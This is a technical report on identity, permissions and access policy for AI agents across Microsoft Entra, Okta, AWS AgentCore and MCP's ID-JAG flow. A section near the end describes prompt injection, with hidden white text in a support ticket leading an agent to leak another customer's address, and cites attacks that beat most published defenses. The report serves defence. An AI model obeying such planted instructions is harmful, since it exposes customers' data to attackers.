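Datadog reports a limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant. According to the Microsoft FAQ, this limit applies only to other companies' platforms, and only when they create agents under their own permissions instead of a signed-in user's. Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot Studio are exempt. Microsoft also limits these outside platforms to a combined 250 active blueprints per tenant, and one platform could use them all.

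Most companies can stay well below these numbers because several copies of the same agent can share an identity. The cap matters more to a platform that creates a new identity for each task and deletes it afterward. With one blueprint, such a platform could run at most 250 tasks at once.

### Okta and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Okta's *Secure an Amazon Bedrock AgentCore agent* describes giving each agent its own key pair. Okta registers the public key and displays the private key once, without keeping a copy. The company running the agent stores the private key in a secrets manager, and the agent uses it to sign statements that are valid for five minutes. A thief who steals one key can impersonate only one agent, whereas a blueprint's credential works for a whole group of agents. But the private key is a long-lived secret that the company has to protect. An agent on AWS can open the secrets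 manager with its AWS role, so it doesn't need another password.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of AWS services for running agents. Its identity service has a directory, which gives each agent a unique identifier, and a vault for the credentials that agents use elsewhere. AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* describes an agent that schedules meetings in a person's Google calendar. The person signs in to a web application, which passes their access token to the agent. The agent sends this token to AgentCore, which checks its signature and expiry time, then issues the agent its own token, tied to that person.

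The first time, the person also has to approve the access at Google. AgentCore then stores Google's access token, along with any refresh token, in the vault under both the agent's ID and the person's, so the agent can't use them for anyone else. AgentCore controls the release of the access token to the agent when it needs the calendar, but Google issues the token and decides what it allows.

All three products let companies register agents from other platforms. AgentCore's directory covers agents that run on AWS and those a company hosts itself. Okta can import an AgentCore agent, and Okta's authentication steps are the same for any platform, but the company must be able to change the agent's code. Microsoft lists Amazon Bedrock and the automation tool n8n among the outside platforms that can create Entra agents, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's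 documentation.

As a result, one agent may have several identities. An AgentCore agent that a company has imported into Okta still runs under an AWS role, and in Okta's example that role lets it call another Bedrock agent. Disabling the agent in Okta stops Okta from issuing it new tokens but doesn't change the AWS role. The inventory should therefore list every identity an agent has and who can disable each one.

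The products also differ in how they handle the people responsible for an agent. Entra requires a named sponsor for each agent. Okta lists an agent's owners, and its guide tells administrators to check them after setup. AWS's article describes an identifier and other metadata for each agent but doesn't mention a human owner. A company that relies on AgentCore should keep its own record of who is responsible for each agent and keep it current.

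### When the responsible person leaves

An employee's access usually ends when the personnel system records that they have left. Nothing similar ends an agent's access, so a person has to notice that nobody needs the agent anymore.

Entra divides this responsibility between sponsors and owners. A sponsor understands what the agent is for and decides whether to keep it, while an owner manages the technical settings. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for every blueprint and agent identity, but owners are optional. If a signed-in user creates an agent through an application without choosing a sponsor, that user normally becomes the sponsor. A company can therefore have a sponsor on record for every agent without anyone having considered who the sponsor should be.

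Sponsors can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which records a September change to Microsoft's documentation. This division seems sensible because a support manager who sees strange summaries can disable the agent without waiting for an engineer, and an engineer can look into the cause before restarting it. But if the company never appointed an owner, only an administrator can turn an agent back on after someone disables it by mistake.

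Another reason to choose owners carefully is that, in Compass Security's tests, the owner of a blueprint could add new credentials to it and use them to sign in as its agents. If a company makes a junior developer the owner of a blueprint whose agents have broad permissions, that developer gets all of those permissions too.

When a sponsor leaves, Entra transfers their agents to their manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that it does so silently unless an administrator has set up notifications. The agents keep running with the same permissions, and their new sponsor, who could be a director after a few departures, may not know they exist.

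Microsoft offers workflow tasks that email the manager and any other sponsors. A company can also make a group the sponsor, so that one departure doesn't leave an agent without one. In a large group, though, each member may assume somebody else is paying attention. A company can test its setup by running the leaver process on a test sponsor and checking who receives a message.

Microsoft is also previewing a policy for inactive agents. By default, according to the documentation log, the policy warns an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455, a year after disabling it. Since owners are optional, administrators should also set the policy's fallback recipients, or the warning may reach nobody.

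An inactivity rule won't catch the morning summary agent, which signs in every day whether or not anyone reads its summaries. For such agents, a person has to confirm from time to time that the work is still useful. A second Microsoft preview feature requires this confirmation and can act against agents whose sponsors don't respond. Okta's guide suggests checking that Okta's periodic access reviews can include the application through which users sign in to the agent.

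These reviews matter more once a company has replaced its stored secrets with federation. When a secret expires after a year, somebody has to renew it and may ask whether the agent is still in use. Federated credentials renew automatically, so nobody gets that reminder.

Shutting down an agent can also leave its identity or user account behind. Rencore, which sells governance tools for Microsoft products, checks for agents whose user account is disabled while the agent identity remains active. Such an agent has lost its mailbox but can still get tokens and act as itself. Deleting the agent identity but not the user account is less dangerous. The account can no longer sign in, according to Microsoft's FAQ, but it stays in the directory without being marked as disabled until someone deletes it by hand.

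## Limiting what an agent may reach

A token limited to certain customers' invoices can replace the support agent's billing key only if the billing application offers a permission that narrow. The identity provider can enforce its own rules about which agents get a token, but a limit written in the token works only if the application enforces it.

### One permission written three ways

If an agent needs a folder of product manuals to write a summary, the simplest request is for a scope such as "files.read". The application's developers decide what that scope covers, and often it's every file that the agent or its user can reach.

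The agent can also request a token for a particular audience, meaning the application that the token is for. The chat application should refuse a token issued for the document application. Without this check, whoever runs one application could use the tokens that agents send it to access another. MCP's authorization rules require a client to name the server it wants a token for, and they forbid the server from passing that token on to another service. Microsoft says every Entra token has exactly one audience, so an agent that uses two MCP servers typically needs two tokens. Restricting the audience does not reduce the number of files a token can open within the document application.

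To ask for a single folder, the agent can send authorization details, a structured description of the access it wants. RFC 9396, an OAuth standard from 2023, defines the format:

```json
[{
  "type": "folder_access",
  "locations": ["documents"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "product-manuals",
  "task": "morning-summary-0412"
}]
```

Only the "type" field is required. The standard lists suggested names for some optional fields, including "locations", "actions" and "identifier", and the designers of each type can add their own, such as "task" here. An authorization server must reject a type it doesn't recognize.

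| Permission | What it opens | Who has to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| "files.read" | Every file within the agent's reach, in any application that accepts the token | The application decides what the label covers. The authorization server only compares it with the grant. |
| "files.read" for the audience "documents" | The same files, in the document application only | The application also has to check that the token names it. |
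| Authorization details | One folder, for one task | The agent's program writes the request, the authorization server validates it, and the application enforces every field. |

The narrowest version can fail in the most ways. If the application ignores "identifier", the token opens every folder while the provider's log shows only one. The "task" field is even weaker, because neither the authorization server nor the application can tell when the summary is finished unless the agent's platform reports it. In practice, a short expiry time has to substitute for the end of the task. An engineer can test these limits with one token by checking that it can't open a file in a neighboring folder, work in a different application, or be used again after the job is done.

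Somebody also has to choose the folder in advance. South describes approving a flexible agent's access ahead of time as "at odds with least privilege", but Entra's design makes advance approval hard to avoid. An agent identity can't open a consent page, according to the change log *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, so an administrator has to approve its on-behalf-of permissions beforehand, through the blueprint. If a job unexpectedly needs a second folder, the agent fails unless it already has more access than most of its jobs require. Narrow permissions therefore suit a predictable job, such as a nightly report, better than an open-ended investigation of customer complaints.

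Administrators can give agent identities custom roles in the Entra directory, but Entra blocks certain highly privileged roles for every agent.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose an employee asks a support agent about a refund, and the support agent calls a billing agent to find the invoice. What the billing agent can reach depends on how it gets its token.

If the support agent hands its token to the billing agent, the application can't tell the two agents apart. The billing agent could instead act as itself, but its permissions may cover every invoice in the company, so Maria might see an invoice she has no right to open. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

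OAuth Token Exchange, defined in RFC 8693, can avoid both outcomes:

1. The support agent sends the billing agent a token that names Maria as the subject and the billing agent as the audience.
2. The billing agent presents that token to the authorization server, along with proof of its own identity. It asks for permission to read one invoice in the billing application.
3. The server checks that the billing agent may act for Maria, then issues a new token for the billing application. Maria is still the subject, and the billing agent appears as the actor.

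If the server grants only what everybody in the chain is allowed to do, the final permissions are

*P* = *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

where *U* is what the person may do and *A*ᵢ is what agent *i* may do on that person's behalf. Another agent can then shrink the set but never enlarge it. If Maria can open invoices for 400 customers and the support agent may ask about only 50 of them, the billing agent gets at most those 50, even if it could read everything when acting as itself.

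However, RFC 8693 lets the server's own policy determine whether to narrow access, so an administrator has to configure the narrowing and should test it. One test is to have the billing agent ask for an invoice outside the 50.

The token can also record the chain. Its "act" field names the current actor and can contain another "act" field for the previous one. In this case the outer field would name the billing agent and the inner one the support agent. Under the standard, applications should base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor, so the entries for earlier actors help investigators work out what happened but don't limit access.

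The delegation chain is easy to lose. South distinguishes delegation, where an agent proves it is acting for a person and remains identifiable, from impersonation, where the agent is indistinguishable from that person. RFC 8693 allows both. If the billing agent leaves out the proof of its own identity, the server may issue a token that names only Maria. The chain also breaks if an agent makes a new request as itself, if a server doesn't copy the earlier actors into the new token, or if the final application logs only the subject. A company can check by sending a harmless request through three agents and looking for all three in the last application's log. If some are missing, each platform can log a shared request number, which at least lets an investigator reconstruct the chain afterward.

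### Which identity Entra's rules apply to

Conditional access is a coarser control than a scope. It determines whether an identity can get a token for an application, while the application determines which folders that identity can reach. Entra checks conditional access rules each time it issues or refreshes an access token. A rule against high-risk agents therefore prevents an agent from getting a new token but doesn't revoke the one it already holds. Some applications can react sooner through continuous access evaluation.

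Each rule depends on the token's subject and its audience. The subject differs between the three ways an agent can act, so an administrator has to aim the rule at a different identity in each case:

| How the agent acts | Identity the rule must target | What the rule can check | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| As itself | The agent identity, or its blueprint | The agent's risk rating | Block |
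| On behalf of a person | The person, directly or through a group | The person's risk, sign-in and location, among other things | Block, allow, or ask the person for more proof |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | The agent's risk rating, plus device and network if it runs on a managed computer | Block, or require an approved device or network |

For an agent acting on a person's behalf, Entra can check access rules when the person signs in to the agent's application and again when the agent exchanges that person's token for one that works with a specific service, such as the mailbox. An administrator can therefore set stricter requirements for mail than for the calendar. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, the location in these rules is where the person signs in, so a rule that allows access only from the office network doesn't stop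 the agent from running somewhere else.

The audience has to be an application registered in the company's tenant. This includes any MCP server the company has built, so if a developer doesn't register a server, the administrator can't select it as the rule's target.

### Why an agent acting as itself can only be allowed or blocked

When an employee's sign-in looks suspicious, Microsoft Entra can require a fingerprint or a code from a phone. Farooque (2026), in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, explains that an agent can't complete these checks because its sign-in is an exchange between machines. An agent hosted in the cloud usually has no device for Entra to inspect either. Entra can therefore only issue the token or refuse it.

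Microsoft warns that unless a company sets a rule for agents, Entra allows every token request from an agent identity or an agent's user account, though the agent still needs permissions in the application. In its guide for autonomous agents, Microsoft suggests a rule that selects all agent identities, excludes the approved ones and blocks the rest. It advises starting in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have done but doesn't block anything, so an administrator must switch the rule on afterward to enforce it.

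A company with hundreds of agents can base access rules on labels instead of selecting agents one at a time. An administrator might give each agent an approval status, such as "in review" or "approved for finance", and match it to labels on applications. Blocking every agent except those labeled "approved" is safer than blocking only those labeled "confidential", because the second rule would let in a new agent that nobody has labeled.

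The one condition available for agent identities is the risk rating. Microsoft lists these signals among those that feed it:

- The agent requests access to something outside its usual pattern.
- Its sign-ins suddenly increase, which may mean that someone is reusing its tokens.
- It makes a run of failed attempts, as an attacker would while looking for a way in.
- A person whose own account looks compromised signs in through it.
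- An administrator marks it as compromised.

Unless a rule uses the risk rating, Entra can record that an agent is high risk and keep issuing tokens to it.

Blocking on a rating can also stop healthy agents. A payroll agent might be quiet for four weeks and then make thousands of requests in a day, which could look like an attack. An employee can clear up a false alarm in seconds by proving who they are, but an agent stays blocked until somebody steps in. If a company has 500 healthy agents and the rating wrongly flags 1% of them on a given day, the rule stops five. Microsoft recommends blocking agent identities only at the high level, while its example for agents' user accounts also blocks at medium. A company would be sensible to run either rule in report-only mode through at least one month-end before enforcing it.

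### Gaps in the rules

Microsoft documents several cases that its rules don't cover:

- A rule for agent identities doesn't apply to agents' user accounts. Selecting the blueprint doesn't help, because that covers only the agent identities made from it.
- A rule for "all users" doesn't apply to agents' user accounts either. Nor does any other choice in the "Users" part of the policy, including groups and directory roles. The administrator has to select these accounts under "Agents".
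- A rule for an agent identity doesn't apply when the agent acts on behalf of a person.
- A rule can't include or exclude an agent's user account according to the groups it belongs to.
- No rule applies when a blueprint creates new agents, or during the intermediate step in which an agent gets its exchange token.
- No rule applies in a tenant that uses security defaults, Microsoft's preset protections for companies that don't write their own.

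Access that never goes through Entra, such as access with an API key, is outside the rules as well.

The on-behalf-of gap is important because, according to Microsoft, this is the most common way for agents to gain access. Suppose a company turns on a rule called "block high-risk agents", and an assistant that answers employees' questions is rated high-risk, perhaps because someone with a compromised account has been using it. The rule stops the assistant when it acts as itself, but not when it acts for employees, which may be nearly all of its work. To stop that work too, an administrator has to notice the rating and either block employees from signing in to the assistant or disable its identity.

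The exemption for the intermediate step is less worrying, because an exchange token can't open Microsoft's own data interface and Entra checks the rules when the agent next asks for a usable token. The exemption for creating agents is more of a problem if an administrator has approved a whole blueprint by excluding it from the blocking rule, because every future agent made from it is also excluded. An attacker who steals the blueprint's credential could then create an agent that is already approved. Approving agents one by one takes more work but closes this route.

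Many companies have groups that Entra fills automatically, for example with every user who is a member rather than a guest. In August, *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) tested such a group rule on a newly created user account for an agent, and the account matched. The account could therefore get any software licenses, files or applications that come with the group. But a conditional access rule restricting the same group wouldn't apply to it.

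The fix is a condition that admits only accounts with no blueprint. The test also showed that these rules treat an empty value ("null") and an empty piece of text ("") differently. If an administrator uses the empty text, the condition matches neither people nor agents, so the group loses all its members. The article recommends trying a new rule on one person and one agent before saving it.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

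Microsoft has closed some of the older gaps. In January, Farooque reported that blocking was the only control for both agent identities and agents' user accounts. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation said that administrators had to target the user accounts all together or not at all. Administrators can now select individual accounts or use labels, and can require an approved device or network, according to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*. These options and the risk condition are still in preview. The device check works only for agents on one type of Microsoft cloud PC. If an administrator applies it to an agent running elsewhere, the agent is blocked and has no way to comply.

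At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced previews of two features that affect agents. Conditional access policy plans let an administrator define shared targets and conditions once, then add individual requirements to them. Microsoft supplies templates for agents. Companies with many existing policies should migrate carefully because, according to another change log, *Conditional Access*, policies copied into a plan apply alongside the originals until somebody removes the originals.

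A Microsoft preview extends Privileged Identity Management, which grants powerful permissions for a limited time, to AI agents. On 3 December, Microsoft (2026) listed a public preview for roles that applications define, which lets an administrator replace a permanent role with a temporary one. Microsoft also offers access packages, which bundle permissions with an approver and an expiry date. Permissions that an administrator grants directly have neither, so they can remain after the project ends.

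Microsoft says that policy plans let a company enforce its intent "for every identity". Many exceptions are on record, so buyers should check this claim before relying on it.

A company can test the coverage by setting up one harmless agent in all three ways, turning on a rule meant to block it, and requesting a token each way. In its sign-in logs, Entra lists requests the agent makes as itself under service principals and requests from the agent's user account under non-interactive users.

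### When a document misleads the agent

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, as researchers did in the GitHub issue. Suppose someone submits a support ticket with an instruction, in white text, to include another customer's address in the reply. The support agent has permission to read tickets, look up customers and send replies. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the agent performs only these routine actions, using genuine tokens whose scopes cover each one. The identity provider issued those tokens earlier and doesn't see the individual requests, so nothing in its log looks wrong.

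Risk signals may catch an attack that takes the agent outside its routine. If the hidden text sends the agent to a payroll system it has never used, the unusual request could raise its risk rating. An attack that stays within the agent's routine would not trigger these signals.

Another approach is to filter the text. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of Prompt Shield, a product for protecting AI applications against prompt injection. Filters can stop familiar attacks, but a determined attacker can keep rewording the text. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

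Narrow permissions limit the damage even when an attack works, as Kalyanasundaram argued about the GitHub case. If the agent's token opens only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, the hidden text might still make the agent send a foolish reply or close the ticket, but the agent can't open the records of the other 199,999 customers.

Limiting how long an agent has access helps less than limiting what it can access. If the agent needs the customer database for ten minutes a day, temporary access cuts its daily exposure from 1,440 minutes to ten. That is excellent protection against a thief who uses a stolen credential at a random time. But malicious instructions in a ticket take effect when the agent reads them, which is likely to be during those ten minutes.

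The permissions an agent has while it is reading text from strangers matter more. A company could have one agent read tickets and another send replies, but this works only if the first agent passes on restricted information, such as a ticket number and a category from a fixed list. If it passes on the customer's text, any hidden instructions in that text also reach the agent that sends replies.

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, measured how much such limits help, using simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with attacks planted in the data. In one defense, the model chose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and couldn't use others afterward. With GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of attacks from roughly half to 7.5%. In 17% of the test cases, though, the tools needed for the honest task were also enough to carry out the attack. Newer models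 may resist these attacks better, but that 17% comes from the tasks and wouldn't change with a better model.

Stricter designs also control where data can go. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, in which one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against a policy. The software could block the agent from sending one customer's address to another, even though the agent has permission to read addresses and send mail.

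CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defense. That seems a small loss for an agent that handles customer records. But the check has to run on the agent's platform, because the identity provider doesn't receive information about where the data came from. Somebody also has to write the policies, and CaMeL doesn't prevent hidden text from making a summary false. If a manager approves refunds based on the morning summary, a misleading ticket can still cost the company money without the agent exceeding its permissions.

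## Letting the provider decide access to other companies' applications

Entra applies its rules when it issues a token, so those rules can't limit access that another company's authorization server grants by itself. Suppose Acme uses a wiki from one vendor and a chat application from another, and its employees sign in to both through Acme's identity provider. Maria, an employee, wants the wiki's AI agent to use recent chat messages. She clicks "connect" in the wiki and "allow" on the chat company's consent page, and the chat company's authorization server gives the wiki an access token and often a refresh token.

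Acme's provider records Maria signing in to the wiki and the chat application, but not that the wiki can now read her chat messages, because the two companies arranged that access between themselves. An administrator can't use the provider to refuse the connection or restrict it to certain employees. The chat application may have a setting that blocks outside connections, but Acme would have to find and maintain a similar setting in every application it uses. The grants that attackers stole from Drift in 2025 were for direct connections of this kind.

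The draft standard *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses the wiki and the chat application to explain how the provider could decide instead. It defines ID-JAG, a signed grant with which the provider approves one application's access to another. Vendors often call the whole arrangement Cross App Access, or XAA. Parecki works for Okta and Campbell for Ping Identity, and both companies sell identity providers.

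### From sign-in to chat messages

With ID-JAG, the wiki gets Maria's messages in five steps:

1. Maria signs in to the wiki through Acme's identity provider. The provider sends the wiki an ID token, which is a signed statement of who she is, and sometimes a refresh token.
2. When the agent needs her chat messages, the wiki sends the ID token back to the provider. It also proves its own identity, names the chat company's authorization server and lists the scopes it wants.
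3. The provider looks up Acme's policy. If an administrator has allowed this connection for Maria, the provider signs an ID-JAG and sends it to the wiki.
4. The wiki presents the grant to the chat company's authorization server, where it proves its identity again with the credential it uses there. The server checks the grant and returns an access token.
5. The wiki uses the access token to fetch the messages.

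Maria notices only the sign-in. The wiki can repeat the later steps whenever it needs a new token. If the provider accepts a refresh token in step 2, the wiki can do this even after her ID token expires.

The ID token proves who Maria is, but the chat company shouldn't accept it, because the provider issued it for the wiki. If companies accepted each other's ID tokens, every application Maria signed in to could collect her data from all the others. An ID-JAG, by contrast, can be used by only one application, at one authorization server.

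The draft also describes an AI agent that connects to a vendor's tool in the same way. The agent first calls the tool without a token. The tool rejects the call and returns the location of its authorization server, whose published settings show whether it supports ID-JAG. If it does, the agent can get a token without interrupting anyone. Otherwise, the agent has to send the user to the vendor's consent page.

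### The fields in the grant

Every ID-JAG has to include the first six rows of this table. The rest are optional.

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| "iss" | Acme's identity provider, which signed the grant |
| "sub" | Maria's identifier at that provider |
| "aud" | The chat company's authorization server |
| "client_id" | The wiki's identifier at the chat company |
| "jti" | A unique number for this grant |
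| "iat" and "exp" | When the provider issued the grant and when it expires |
| "scope" | The kinds of access the provider approved, such as reading messages |
| "resource" | The particular service the wiki wants to reach |
| "authorization_details" | Narrower permissions in the structured format of RFC 9396 |
| "act" | A separate agent that is acting for Maria |

The wiki is registered with both Acme's provider and the chat company, and the two may use different identifiers for it. The provider has to put the chat company's identifier in the grant's "client_id" field, so somebody has to give the provider that identifier. Alternatively, the wiki can use a web address as its identifier everywhere.

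The provider also has to identify Maria in a way the chat company recognizes. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) warns that a mistake in matching accounts can split one employee into two users. WorkOS, which sells software for receiving these grants, recommends matching on the "sub" field and using the email address only to find older accounts.

If Maria has never opened the chat application, the chat company may create an account for her from the details in the grant. An agent could then use an account in her name before she knows it exists. An administrator can check whether the company does this by running the flow for a test employee who has no chat account.

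### What each party checks

In step 3, the provider checks that it issued the ID token to the same application now presenting it. Then it applies the administrator's policy to the whole request, including the person, the requesting application, the destination and the scopes. It can also require a stronger sign-in, in which case the wiki has to send Maria back to the provider, where she might use a security key, before it tries again. A job running overnight would have to wait until she returned.

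In step 4, the chat company's server checks the grant's signature and expiry time. It rejects a grant whose "aud" field names any other server. It also checks that "client_id" matches the application that has just proved its identity, which prevents another of the server's clients from using a grant meant for the wiki.

A valid signature isn't enough, because identity providers serve many companies. Suppose an attacker opens their own account with the same provider, creates a user there with Maria's email address and connects the account to their own wiki subscription. The wiki could then present a properly signed grant in the name of someone with Maria's address. To prevent this, the chat company needs a list of trusted issuers for each customer, and WorkOS says it must reject any issuer not on that customer's list. Notion, for example, accepts grants from a company's Okta address only after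 the company's administrator confirms the address. A vendor can test its own server by presenting a grant from an unrelated test account, which the server should refuse.

The chat application itself never sees the grant. It trusts its own authorization server and accepts the access tokens which that server issues.

### The provider can refuse, but the chat company still decides

Suppose the wiki asks to read new messages, read old ones and post replies. Acme doesn't want agents posting, so the provider leaves the posting scope out of the grant. The chat company doesn't open old messages to outside applications, so its server removes the scope for reading them. The wiki can then read only new messages.

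| Decision | Acme's provider | The chat company |
|---|---|---|
| May the wiki ask on Maria's behalf? | Can refuse to issue a grant | Can refuse to accept one |
| What may it do? | Can remove scopes from the grant | Chooses the scopes in the access token |
| How long does it last? | Sets the lifetime of the grant | Sets the lifetime of the access token |
| Which messages does it actually get? | No say once the grant is issued | Enforces the token's limits |

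The provider makes the authorization decision instead of each employee, but each server still makes a decision of its own. InfoQ (2026) describes the decision as moving to the provider from both employees and servers, whereas Parecki and colleagues write that the server "keeps independent control over its own access tokens". The provider can stop a connection by itself but can't guarantee one, and it depends on the chat company to respect the limits in the grant.

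Acme can test those limits with a grant that only allows reading. An engineer sends the grant to the chat company's server along with a request for permission to post, then tries to post a message with the resulting token. If the message appears, the provider's restriction had no effect, even though the provider's log shows that it left out the posting scope.

The grant and the access token can have very different lifetimes. In the draft's example, the provider's grant lasts five minutes, while the chat company's access token lasts 24 hours. The grant's lifetime limits how long the wiki has to request a token, while the token lifetime that the chat company chooses largely determines how long an agent keeps access after the provider starts refusing new grants.

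Even so, the provider gets regular chances to refuse. The draft advises the chat company not to issue a refresh token, so once the grant has expired, the wiki has to go back to Acme's provider for another. The provider decides about once a day with 24-hour access tokens and about 24 times a day with one-hour tokens. Renewals happen in the background, so shorter lifetimes don't make Maria sign in more often.

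Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* makes a similar case for short token lifetimes, saying that administrators can shorten them without slowing people down. But the company's help page, *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*, explains that the authorization server and the identity provider control the lifetimes. An administrator can therefore shorten an access token's lifetime only if the vendor offers a setting for it, which is worth asking about before signing a contract.

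### Where the flow doesn't fit

Both applications have to use the same identity provider for sign-in, so the flow works best when many vendors serve the same employer. Acme can't use ID-JAG for a project tracker where employees have local passwords, because the tracker has no basis for trusting a grant from Acme's provider. ID-JAG alone also wouldn't be enough for South's financial adviser agent, because the bank and the other companies would first have to agree on a provider they all trust to identify the customer.

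The requesting application should also be able to keep its credential secret. A service on a vendor's servers can, but a program on a laptop often can't, because someone with the laptop can extract the credential. An attacker could then use it with a stolen grant to pose as the program. The draft says programs without a protected credential should send the user to the vendor's consent page, which creates the direct connection that the provider can't see. For added protection, an application can use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession to tie the grant to a private key.

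Each additional company requires another grant. If the chat company's own agent needs a file from a document vendor, it can't pass along the grant it received from the wiki and needs a new one from a provider that the document vendor trusts. This adds setup work and another round trip, but it lets the provider refuse access at every company boundary, which the offline tokens that South describes don't allow.

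The draft's most important limit for agents is that it doesn't explain how to identify each agent separately. A request can include an "actor token" for the agent, and the grant has the optional "act" field, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for both to later extensions. If the wiki runs 20 agents under one registration, the chat company sees only the wiki acting for Maria, whichever agent made the request. An administrator who wants to block one agent has to do it inside the wiki.

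This omission is probably wise until someone works out the checks. The draft warns that an application could combine a genuine token for Maria with one for an unrelated or less trusted agent to get a grant that overstates what the agent may do. An extension would have to verify that the agent may act for that person through that application.

An ID-JAG also always names a person, so it doesn't suit an agent that acts as itself, such as the one that writes the morning summary. Carleton proposed a separate grant for such agents in an August 2026 draft. The platform that runs the agent would vouch for the agent's properties, and the receiving company would use them to decide which permissions to grant. The draft doesn't cover access on behalf of a person, but Carleton intends the grant to work alongside methods that do.

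ID-JAG may still change. It is an IETF draft, and these expire after six months unless their authors replace them. Parecki and colleagues published version 04 on 21 May 2026, so it was due to expire on 22 November. Version 03 dropped advice against sending an actor token, and version 04 made the grant work better with applications that use SAML, an older sign-in standard. A company that writes its own software for the flow should check for a successor to version 04 before relying on a particular field.

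### Adoption through MCP

Most of the visible adoption has come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On 18 June 2026, the MCP project declared its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension stable, although ID-JAG, the grant it relies on, is still a draft. An administrator approves an MCP server once in the identity provider, and the AI application then uses ID-JAG to connect each employee whose groups and roles allow it.

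Okta was the first supported identity provider. On the client side, Anthropic built the extension into Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft added a preview to its code editor, Visual Studio Code. Seven companies supported the extension on their servers at the start: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Anthropic moved its version from beta to general availability on 24 August, according to WorkOS, and added Datadog, Notion and Slack.

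The list of identity providers grew more slowly. In late August, Okta was still the only one that worked with Claude, and Slack says the same on its help page. The project's announcement names Microsoft among the adopters, but the Microsoft product it describes is the code editor, which could mislead a company that uses Entra. Atlassian's *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)*, a customer request in the company's issue tracker, notes that nobody had formally tested Entra with Atlassian's MCP server. The combination might work, but a customer would have to test it without instructions.

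Version 26.7 of Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, can accept an ID-JAG as an experimental feature, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, by two Hitachi engineers who contribute to the project. In September, the code that would let Keycloak issue one was still under review, so a company that signs its employees in through Keycloak couldn't yet use it to decide their access to other vendors' applications. The project also advised against using the experimental feature in production.

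In *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, Posta, Pathan and Kobler list more than 20 other companies that are working on support, including Cloudflare, Docker and Zoom. The list mixes identity providers with applications and developer tools, so it's a poor guide to whether a particular company can use the flow, which requires a client, a server and an identity provider that all support it.

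Companies that build their own agents can use a gateway instead of programming the exchanges into each one. Posta and colleagues describe one that gets the grant and the access token, then forwards the agent's request. It can also store credentials that a laptop program couldn't protect. However, if several agents share one gateway configuration, the provider and the vendor may see them as one client. A company that wants to be able to refuse one agent but not the others should register each agent separately.

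The vendors' servers need changes too. An MCP client can often register itself automatically when it first connects to a server, but this doesn't work with Anthropic's version of the extension, because the provider puts a fixed client identifier in every grant and the server has to know it beforehand. According to WorkOS, the extension also has no effect on a server without authentication, since that server never refuses a request and so never triggers Claude's request for a token.

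Even at a company with all the required products, the extension may cover only some of its employees' connections. According to Anthropic, an administrator can leave ordinary browser sign-in switched on alongside the managed route. Claude tries the managed route first and, if that fails, asks the employee to sign in individually. This helps during an outage, but if Claude treats a refusal by the provider as a failure, an employee the provider has just refused could connect directly to the same application.

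Administrators can close this gap by requiring a connector to go through the provider. To check the setting, they can remove a test employee from the approved group and try to connect as that person. Employees can still add personal connectors for other services, so Acme needs to keep looking for direct grants after setting up the managed connectors.

### Removing the consent screen

When the provider approves a connection, Maria no longer sees a page asking whether an agent may read her messages. One reason to remove that page is consent fatigue. The Agentic AI Foundation article argues that constant prompts lead people to approve requests by reflex, which South also warned about. An administrator who reviews a connection once, with time to look into the vendor, may make a better decision than 2,000 employees who each decide in a hurry.

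Central approval also makes the rules consistent. Without it, the Model Context Protocol project says, access depends on what each user happened to authorize. Employees can also choose the wrong account on a consent page and connect a work tool to their personal files. Parecki, quoted by Posta and colleagues, calls individual approval "the wrong model" for a company and says the decision belongs to the IT administrator. Okta sells the product that puts this into practice, but its argument is reasonable for data that belongs to the employer.

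The old arrangement was sometimes plainly worse. Supabase's security chief said that people using its database service through Claude had to be organization owners or work with personal access tokens. Kilic and gregnr (2026) write in *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server* that the managed version keeps access within each person's existing permissions.

The consent page, however, let Maria see that the connection existed and refuse it. She may have used her work chat to tell a colleague about an illness or complain about her manager, and she might not want an agent to summarize those conversations even if Acme has the right to allow it. Under the managed flow, she may not know that the agent can read them. Even if the employer should decide whether to approve a connection, as Okta argues, it can still owe its staff an explanation.

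WorkOS notes that vendors also used the page to ask people which account, workspace and scopes an application should get. Now the administrator and the vendor have to settle these choices in advance for whole groups of employees. Maria might have allowed the agent into one workspace and kept it out of another, but a policy for her department may not make that distinction.

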